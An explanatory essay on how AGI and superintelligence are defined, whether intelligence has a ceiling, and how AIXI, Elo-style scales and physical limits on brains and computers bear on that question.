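# The gap between artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and whether intelligence has a ceiling

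## What AGI, superintelligence and an intelligence ceiling mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people in almost every domain. An intelligence ceiling is a level that AI could not pass, in principle or in practice. Researchers disagree about how wide the gap between AGI and ASI is and whether AI could cross it. Progress might level off near human ability because of some limit in physics, mathematics, training data or the pace of research, or it might continue far beyond that level. Some of the disagreement arises because writers often use the same term for quite different systems.

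### From the ultraintelligent machine to levels of AGI

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) takes that passage as the starting point for a mathematical study of the process in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

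In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. It could be a single computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they manage things that no single person can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term more loosely, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

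AGI has a messier history. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", trace the term to a 1997 article on military technology and go through nine definitions of it or of neighbouring ideas. They then propose a scale on which most of these can sit. A system's level depends on how well it performs across most non-physical tasks, including the task of learning new skills:

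- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

A general system at the Superhuman level is an ASI. AlphaFold is also superhuman, but only at predicting the shapes of proteins, so it counts as narrow AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues place this definition at the Exceptional level. They place several older academic definitions two levels lower, at Competent, so people who use the term "AGI" may mean systems of different ability.

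Each percentile compares a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. Its X-ray readings are compared with those of radiologists, and its contracts with those of contract lawyers, rather than with the work of the median adult, who can do neither task. No one person has ordinary professional skill in most fields, so a Competent AGI would have a wider range of skills than any individual, while being unremarkable in any one field.

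### How the definition sets the size of the gap

Google DeepMind's report on the subject, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, came out in June 2026, and they revised it in November. They use AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and say that this corresponds to Competent AGI. (Given the percentile rule, the match is loose: the median human and the median skilled human are far apart on anything that takes training.)

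Their bar for ASI is much higher than Good's or Bostrom's. An ASI must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It should also finish in a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000, this means doing at least as well in one year as the experts would in 200,000 person-years of work. The requirement applies across virtually all domains of human activity. On tasks where a large group would be a hindrance, the standard is the performance of the best individual or the best-sized group. An ASI therefore has to outperform roughly the scientific community, which Bostrom did not accept as a superintelligence.

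The date is fixed at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. Limiting the group to 2010 tools and ten years rules this out. Nobody can run such a test, but it describes a scale, about that of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

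Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition based on "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. This could be a much higher bar, since people might still contribute usefully well after AI has overtaken unaided experts. They rejected the definition partly because it could wrongly suggest that humans would no longer be needed, when even humans who could add no cognitive work would still have to use the system for things that humans find worthwhile.

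| Definition | Whom the system must match or beat | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median adult who has the skill | Most cognitive tasks |
| Exceptional AGI (Morris and colleagues) | 99% of adults who have the skill | Most cognitive tasks |
| ASI (Morris and colleagues) | Every individual human | A wide range of tasks |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | The best human brains, by a wide margin | Practically every field |
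| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all domains |
| Human obsolescence (Genewein and colleagues) | The same system with a large group of humans helping it | General intelligence overall |

If AGI is defined as OpenAI defines it and ASI as in the levels paper, the gap between them is small, from better than 99% of skilled people to better than all of them. Percentiles only rank people, though, so they give little indication of how much extra ability that last step takes. The gap is larger if it runs from the median person to a machine that outworks a research field. A system equal to the leading human expert in every subject, but no better, would be most of the way to ASI on the levels scale. For Genewein and colleagues, it would be somewhere in between, arguably a form of superintelligence but well short of what they mean by ASI. Forecasts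 of the time from AGI to ASI are therefore hard to compare unless both terms are clearly defined.

### Jagged capabilities

AI abilities do not rise evenly, although all these definitions treat "human level" as a line that a system crosses once. AI can be far above people at some tasks and below them at others, a profile researchers call jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. A model can even answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same.

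The profile also changes over time. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics. By late 2026 mathematics was one of the models' strongest areas. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's achievements a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also describe clear weaknesses in continual learning (picking up new knowledge after training), tasks with very long inputs and robust planning.

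A single overall score hides how uneven a model's abilities are. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) rated GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way to AGI, both now old models, and warned that strong abilities can hide weak ones. For instance, a model that looks up documents can seem to have a good memory when it does not. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the levels scale, breaks human cognition into separate abilities that an AGI should match, which is more useful than one number. Any single model may also understate what current AI can do. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) suggests combining the strengths of different models to reduce the unevenness.

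The human side of the comparison is also hard to define, because people differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the results. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as the basis of a theoretical definition. This seems right as a point about formal theory, but the comparison is still useful. A program that beats every living chess player, for example, is above human level at chess however human level is defined. On each task, human level is a range from the beginner or typical adult to the best person alive, and an AI with uneven abilities enters and leaves that range at different times for different tasks.

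A system becomes an AGI only when it reaches the human median on most tasks, and by then it will already surpass all humans on some others, as Genewein and colleagues expect of the first AGI. An ASI has to excel at virtually everything, so much of the remaining progress toward ASI would come from improving the system's weakest abilities. An AI could transform mathematics or drug design for years without qualifying as an ASI.

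### Kinds of ceiling

People who say that intelligence "must have a limit" can mean several unrelated things. Ord distinguishes six levels at which AI capability might plateau.

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn facts about the world. It could still lose a game that favors its opponent, and it might find chaotic systems impossible to predict. A related limit is how much intelligence a given amount of resources can produce. Even with the best possible hardware and algorithms, a system confined to our solar system would have the energy of only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.

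Other ceilings apply only to a particular way of building AI. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, which is a limit of the hardware paradigm. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of program running on the same computers, which Ord calls a limit of the algorithmic paradigm. A new kind of chip or algorithm would remove such a ceiling, but nobody can say when one will be found. Training data may also impose a limit, because existing data covers some subjects poorly, especially knowledge that depends on context or that people cannot put into words.

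Finally, the rise might stall before reaching any of these ceilings because of some flaw or limitation in the AI that began it. This kind of ceiling would be partly accidental, since an intelligence explosion that started from a different system might end at a different level. Ord criticises the tacit assumption that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself.

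A limit on pace is different from all of these. If each round of AI building better AI takes some minimum time, AI will improve more slowly than the most dramatic models predict, but it can still improve a great deal.

A ceiling could also apply to results. A system might keep getting more intelligent while its extra intelligence achieved less and less. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living organisms or economies run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately, and that building things takes time, energy and materials however clever the builder. Ord counts some of this under the limits of intelligence itself, but the two ceilings are worth separating because they depend on different evidence. Facts about chips and neural networks help in estimating how intelligent a machine could become, but are almost no help in estimating how much more a cleverer biologist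 would discover.

### Why a bound need not be a near one

Superintelligence would certainly have limits, but it is harder to say how close humans are to them. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades machine performance within a single domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal, where optimal means that nothing could do better. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every domain. Optimal performance is enough because humans have already reached the ceiling in some domains. Careful players of noughts and crosses, for example, play perfectly, so no intelligence can beat them at the game.

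Let H be the level of the best humans at some task, B the highest level that physics and mathematics permit, and P the level at which AI development actually stalls, which cannot be higher than B. In noughts and crosses, B equals H, but most domains are not obviously like that. A proof that some problem is unsolvable, or that a computer of a given size can only work so fast, shows that B is finite. A finite limit can still be very high. Yudkowsky's comparison is with a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone. To conclude that AI will never be much better than people, one also has to show that B or P is close to H. For scientific research or engineering, that takes evidence about the task itself.

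Genewein and colleagues also say that their list of fundamental limits, which runs from the speed of light to the incompleteness of mathematics, does not easily yield predictions about whether an ASI could, for example, cure ageing. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many AIs work together, because computers can run faster, hold more in memory and copy themselves exactly. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom similarly says in his 2014 book that nobody knows how intelligent a mind can be, but that machines can be much more intelligent than biological minds.

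Both are claims about what is possible, not forecasts. B may be far above H even if P is not. For instance, an AI that learned only from human writing might stop improving at about the level of its best sources, even though much higher levels are possible.

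## Whether intelligence can be measured on a scale with a top

Asking how far the best humans are from the highest possible intelligence assumes that both can be placed on the same scale. IQ tests do not provide such a scale, because an IQ score only ranks a person among other people. A few researchers have tried to define a scale that would fit any agent. The best known of these has a top, but nobody knows where a human would fall on it.

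### The formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. (Both are also co-authors of the Google DeepMind report.) An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. A game of chess might pay 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the agent's results over every environment:

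Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is one environment, including its rule for giving rewards, so each μ is also a task.
- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer could simulate, whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, between 0 and 1.
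- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. IQ tests reward the same preference. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58, which would be marked wrong on the test.

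The formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts randomly scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low because it can only play chess, which is a single and fairly complex task. An agent that merely keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations scores higher than both, and its score rises further if it remembers more of the past or looks more than one step ahead.

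Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would fall on their scale. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, thinks every human would score quite low, because people are bad at most possible problems, which are nothing like the ones they face. One of his examples is picking out the two pixels on a television screen that have the same colour.

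The measure also ignores how much computing an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Ord cites a contrasting view from the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn many skills efficiently. By that definition, a system that needed a thousand times more training data than another to reach the same skill would be less intelligent.

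### How AIXI learns and plans

The agent at the top of this scale is AIXI, which Hutter had already defined before the measure existed. It works in a cycle:

1. AIXI starts with every program that could be producing what it observes. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so short programs begin as the likeliest explanations.
2. After each observation, it discards every program that would have produced something different. This is all the learning it does.
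3. It then looks ahead. For each action available now, it works out how each remaining program would respond, which action would be best after each response, and so on to the end of its lifetime.
4. It averages the total reward over all these futures, using the programs' weights, and takes the action with the highest average. Then it returns to step 2.

In the number puzzle, the rule "add 2" and the polynomial both fit the first four numbers. The rule has a shorter program, so AIXI would give 10 a higher probability than 58. If the next number were 58, AIXI would drop the rule and keep the polynomial.

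AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. As Genewein and colleagues explain, an action that is likely to reveal something useful leads to higher rewards later, so it already scores well in step 4.

AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Υ is a weighted average of an agent's expected reward across all environments, and AIXI always chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the same weights. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations. AIXI's rank as the most intelligent agent therefore follows from the definition and is not a new finding about minds.

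An agent with the best average score can still do badly at particular tasks. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. A player who says yes gets the note, except in round 13, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will be saying yes every time. AIXI would do the same and be shot, while a player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

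### Why AIXI cannot be computed, and what approximations show

No computer can run AIXI. Calculating an environment's weight means finding the shortest program for it, and there is no general way to tell whether a shorter program that is still running will ever produce the right output. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a stronger result in *On the Computability of AIXI*, that even a program that runs forever and keeps revising its answer cannot always settle on the action AIXI would take. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and the program might never be able to establish that they are tied. Such a program can eventually settle on an action within some small margin of the best, but nobody could tell when it had done so.

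Approximations that always finish are possible but take a great deal of computation. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) constructed a version of AIXI called AIXItl that is more intelligent than any other agent limited to programs of length l and computing time t. Its own computing time is of the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30, and every further bit doubles it. Cruder approximations work on small problems. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that a single approximate AIXI agent had learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

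According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), a computable agent can get as close to the top of the scale as anyone likes. It could store AIXI's first k moves in a giant table, and if later rewards count for less and less, a large enough k makes the remaining difference in score negligible. But no computable agent can equal AIXI's score, so for every computable agent there is a better one, with the improvements shrinking as the score approaches the top.

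This result concerns what exists in mathematics, and such a table would be far too large to build. But nothing in the theory makes the human level a natural stopping point. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from approximations that keep improving with more computing power, though they warn that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal step up in intelligence. They add that training a large model to predict text can be regarded as a limited approximation of the prediction half of AIXI, which gives some reason to think that today's methods could go a long way. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

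### The choice of reference machine

A toy example shows the main weakness of the scale. Suppose there are only three tasks, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on them, and agent B scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. A's weighted total is 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.0125 = 0.5875, which is slightly higher than B's total of 0.5625.

But program length depends on the programming language. On another reference machine, the third task might have the shortest program and the first task the longest, which would reverse the weights.

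| | Weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.5875 | 0.2875 |
| Agent B (0.6, 0.6, 0.9) | 0.5625 | 0.675 |

Now B wins easily, though neither agent has changed.

Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching reference machines changes each program's length by a limited number of bits. The usual defence is that the choice of machine therefore hardly matters. The limit is reassuring for prediction because it also limits the number of extra mistakes, but it is much less reassuring for a ranking. In the toy example, no program's length changes by more than two bits.

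Leike and Hutter showed how bad the problem can get by designing a reference machine with a very short program for a "dogmatic" world. This world looks normal as long as the agent follows some fixed set of habits, but once the agent departs from them, it never receives any reward again. An AIXI that uses this machine assigns a high probability to being in such a world. It can find out that it isn't only by breaking the habits, so it keeps to them unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If the habits are bad ones, this AIXI will score close to the lowest possible when measured with an ordinary reference machine. In one of their examples, it correctly predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence, when guessing at random would get half of them right.

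The measure can be rigged in the same way. For any computable agent, some reference machine gives a score close to the maximum, even if the agent never does anything. Hutter, who invented AIXI, concluded with Leike that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory.

One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. They suggested limiting the number of states and symbols it uses. Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another and found that the calculation has no stable answer. If a machine must be close to a standard one, someone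 still has to choose the standard. This requirement also gives little protection if closeness is measured in only one direction. If AIXI will abandon its habits only when it expects them to earn a reward below 0.001, the rigged machine needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

Another reply is to change the agent. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to AIXI exploring too little to overcome its initial assumptions. A variant called BayesExp explores more, and in the long run its average performance approaches the best possible regardless of the reference machine. However, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

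The weights could also be based on something other than program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, endorses measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting the measure to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future. That would make the scale more relevant, but many of AIXI's guarantees would be lost, and someone would have to decide which tasks count as interesting.

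I think the best reply is that some comparisons do not depend on the weights at all.

If B's reward on the first task rose from 0.6 to 0.95, B would beat A on every task, so it would score higher on any reference machine. Even someone who rejects the simplicity weights, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does, could accept that result.

This works only for a limited set of tasks. Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any agent, however foolish, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes a given rival for doing anything else. So nothing could be smarter than humans at every conceivable task, but nobody cares about tasks contrived in this way. The comparison has a clear meaning for tasks such as proving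 theorems, designing drugs and running companies.

### Whether many dimensions make "smarter than humans" meaningless

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the comparison altogether. In "The Myth of Superhuman AI", a 2017 article for Wired, Kelly argues that intelligence is "not a single dimension", so that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Minds have many separate abilities, and no mind can be best at all of them because engineering always involves trade-offs. Kelly adds that reason is presumably finite and asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit. (A further objection, that progress depends on more than intelligence, concerns results and not measurement.)

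Hoel turned the point about trade-offs into a more general argument. Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorems show that if an algorithm does better than average on one class of problems, it must do worse on others. Hoel thinks a looser version of this principle holds for evolution, engineering and minds, though he does not rely on the theorems themselves, which treat all possible problems alike. No organism could withstand heat better than deep-sea vent bacteria, divide faster than ordinary bacteria and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel regards a superintelligence as a similar fantasy that can be defined but never built, and thinks specialists would always outcompete it.

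Kelly is right that no single number captures everything about a mind. Any overall score needs a rule for combining abilities, and different rules can rank the same systems differently. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten abilities using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven systems. With just two abilities, for example, a system that scores 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher ordinary average than one that scores 0.4 on both (0.5 against 0.4), but a lower geometric mean (0.3 against 0.4).

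"Smarter than humans" can still be a meaningful description. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, accept that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI may run into bottlenecks. They point out that the same is true of animals, yet humans far outdo chimpanzees. A chimpanzee may be better than most people at finding food in a forest, but chimpanzees do not build spacecraft, and their survival now depends largely on human decisions. The example shows that a gap can be enormous even when no single dimension measures it, though it cannot show that AI will open up a similar gap over people.

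The trade-off argument has a similar weakness. Legg and Hutter note that the standard no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to their measure, because it does not weight all environments equally. Hoel's looser principle is harder to refute, but a reader replying to the essay observed that humans are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and humans may be far from that limit. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, whereas strict trade-offs would make them worse at others. This is evidence about human brains, and AI abilities are more uneven, but it counts against the idea that being good at reasoning generally makes a mind worse at something else.

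Events have also weakened Hoel's claim about specialists. When the essay first appeared in 2017, AI consisted mostly of separate systems for different jobs, and game-playing programs that did well at some video games failed at others. Hoel has since acknowledged that individual systems now do well at many tasks. He expects human-equivalent general AI within a lifetime but still considers true superintelligence impossible. The dispute is now about how far general ability can rise, not whether it can exist. It includes Kelly's question of whether humans are at the limit, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

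### Scales with no built-in top

Most practical scales of ability are much narrower in scope than universal intelligence. They rate systems by how often those systems succeed, and many have no maximum value.

Chess uses the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is D points above an opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change nothing. However strong a player is, the formula leaves room for another who would beat that player 99 times in 100.

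The Elo scale has no upper limit, but skill at chess presumably does, because nobody can do better than perfect play. A perfect player's rating would be the highest that anyone could keep up against the same opponents, but we can't work out that rating from the Elo formula.

Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, applies much the same idea to questions. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

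P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a = 1, it rises to 88% when ability is two units higher than difficulty and to 98% when it is four units higher. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of results. Test-takers do not all need to answer the same questions, as long as there is enough overlap.

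The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does this for AI models, using whole benchmarks in place of single questions. An old model and a new one may have no useful test in common, because any test hard enough to challenge the new one is too hard for the old one. The index links them through models in between. Genewein and colleagues call this technique benchmark stitching and recommend it for extrapolating AI progress. Like Elo, the index has no natural zero or unit, so its scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

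The index has no maximum either, but the tests behind it do. If a model answered every question correctly, the data would show only that its ability was well above the level of the hardest question, and someone would have to write harder questions.

### When a plateau is an effect of the scale

Suppose that a chess program gains 400 Elo points every ten years, and that we compare it with an opponent who never improves. Ignoring draws, its record would look like this:

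| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.990 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |

All three columns describe the same program. Its progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds, but seems to have almost stopped after ten years when measured by expected score.

Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of an underlying strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Papers that contrast chess AI's "linear" progress with faster progress elsewhere could therefore just as well have called the chess progress exponential. There may be no fact about which scale is right.

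Whether a quantity goes to infinity can also depend on the scale. Ord's example is a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. As its reliability approaches 100%, the average time between its failures grows without limit. The same caution applies to the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system could still be poor at learning from few examples or at picking up new skills after training.

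A flattening curve is weak evidence of an intelligence ceiling, because scores on any test marked out of 100% must level off near the maximum even if the underlying ability is rising steadily. Diminishing returns are also weak evidence unless they are measured in units that matter for their own sake, such as patients cured or the cost of a finished piece of work. A straight line on an Elo chart, meanwhile, does not show that there is plenty of room left, because it could continue right up to perfect play and then stop.

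Some facts hold on every scale that ranks systems in the same order. If no possible player can beat a certain chess program, for example, that is true on all such scales. Evidence of a real plateau would have to be of this kind. Newer systems with more computing power might stop beating older ones, or stop solving problems that the older ones could not, even though unsolved problems of the same sort remain. How close humans are to the best possible system, however, depends on the scale. The same gap may be a hundredth of a point on one scale and a factor of a thousand on another, so a claim that humans are close needs to state what the better system could do that people cannot.

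## The limits set by physics and how far brains are from them

Intelligence has no agreed unit, but we can at least compare a brain's energy use, speed and memory with those of the best computer that physics allows. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes. Its signals are slow, and the birth canal limits the size of the skull at birth.

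### Why brains may be near a limit of their own

The journalist Douglas Fox sets out the case in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) that evolution has little room left to improve on neurons. Energy is one constraint. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the calories the body burns at rest, and 65% in newborns. Evolution might find a way around the limit that the birth canal places on head size, but the wiring of a larger brain would still cause problems.

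In most mammals, bigger brains have bigger neurons, which can each connect to more neurons but sit further apart. The axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, must then be longer, so signals take more time to arrive. Signals take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%.

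Primates partly avoid this because their neurons are hardly larger in species with larger brains. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms.

Smaller neurons would be too noisy. A neuron fires by opening ion channels, protein valves so small that ordinary heat can open them by accident. These errors average out across many channels, but a thin axon has room for only a few. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become unusable at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but would take more energy to open.

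This calculation is the best evidence for a limit, because it rests on the physics of the channels. Scientific American also reports that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for vision, smell and memory, which could mean the design is hard to improve. That is weaker evidence, since a solution can be common without being the best. Laughlin expects diminishing returns and doubts there is a hard limit.

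Evolution built brains under restrictions that engineers mostly do not face. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists a small space, a small energy supply, a genome of limited size, slow and unreliable parts, and the need for the brain to grow and maintain itself. Evolution also could not redesign the brain from scratch. Like the brain's parts, transistors get noisier as they shrink, but a chipmaker can switch to a different technology, while animals are stuck with parts that evolved half a billion years ago.

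A data centre can fill a warehouse and have its own power station. Its parts are also much faster than a brain's. A neuron fires perhaps once a second on average, while a processor's clock ticks about a billion times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, and light travels about three million times faster.

### Whether evolution stopped at an optimum

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that the human level is not a special point on the scale of intelligence. Evolution raised intelligence in small steps, and the first species able to start a technological civilisation did so before evolution could add much more. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, or some 500 human generations. On this view, humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have built a civilisation.

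The timing does not fit perfectly. Fossil skulls from around 300,000 years ago already held brains within the modern range of size, so most of the growth was over long before anyone farmed. If civilisation had interrupted a steady rise in intelligence, we would expect brains to have kept growing almost until it began. Perhaps they went on improving in ways that skulls do not show. Or perhaps evolution had reached a balance, because the benefits of a cleverer brain no longer outweighed the extra food it needed and the more dangerous births.

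Bostrom's conclusion holds either way, because such a balance does not maximise intelligence. Evolution favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and a brain twice as good at reasoning that needed another meal a day might have left fewer. People also differ widely in ability although their brains use the same kinds of cell and about the same energy, so the typical person must be some way below what neurons can do. This removes one reason to expect a ceiling at the human level, but we cannot tell from it how far above that level a ceiling might be.

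### The bounds on energy, speed and memory

Landauer's limit, which dates from 1961, is the minimum energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases a bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the output no longer shows which pair went in. The lost information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts it at 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit. A colder computer would need less.

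For speed, Hans Bremermann proposed in 1962 that a computer of mass M can process at most

Mc²/h bits per second

where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. This comes to about 10^47 bits per second for each gram. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) would replace it with a limit of about 10^43 for any processor that works serially, whatever its mass. Bremermann's derivation relied on the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes the validity of that treatment as "largely disputed".

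The Margolus–Levitin theorem is on firmer ground. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a physical system needs a minimum time to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one:

t ≥ πħ/2E

Here ħ is h divided by 2π, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives the resulting maximum as 6 × 10^33 operations per second per joule. The computer contains this energy and can keep it, whereas it has to give off the energy in Landauer's formula as heat.

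Even this is not a complete speed limit for computers. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes theoretical quantum systems whose clock speed can be arbitrarily high relative to their energy. Jordan argues that a limit on speed also requires assumptions about how densely computers can store information and how fast they can send it.

The Bekenstein bound concerns memory. A sphere of radius R that contains total energy E, including the energy of its mass, can have an entropy S of at most

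S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

in the form given by *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015). Dividing by k ln 2 turns entropy into bits. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the result is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

The physicist Don Page explains in *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) that whether the bound holds depends on how R, E and S are defined. For instance, a long enough loop of coaxial cable coiled inside the sphere can violate the bound by any factor if E excludes the cable's own energy. Horacio Casini has proved a version with more careful definitions.

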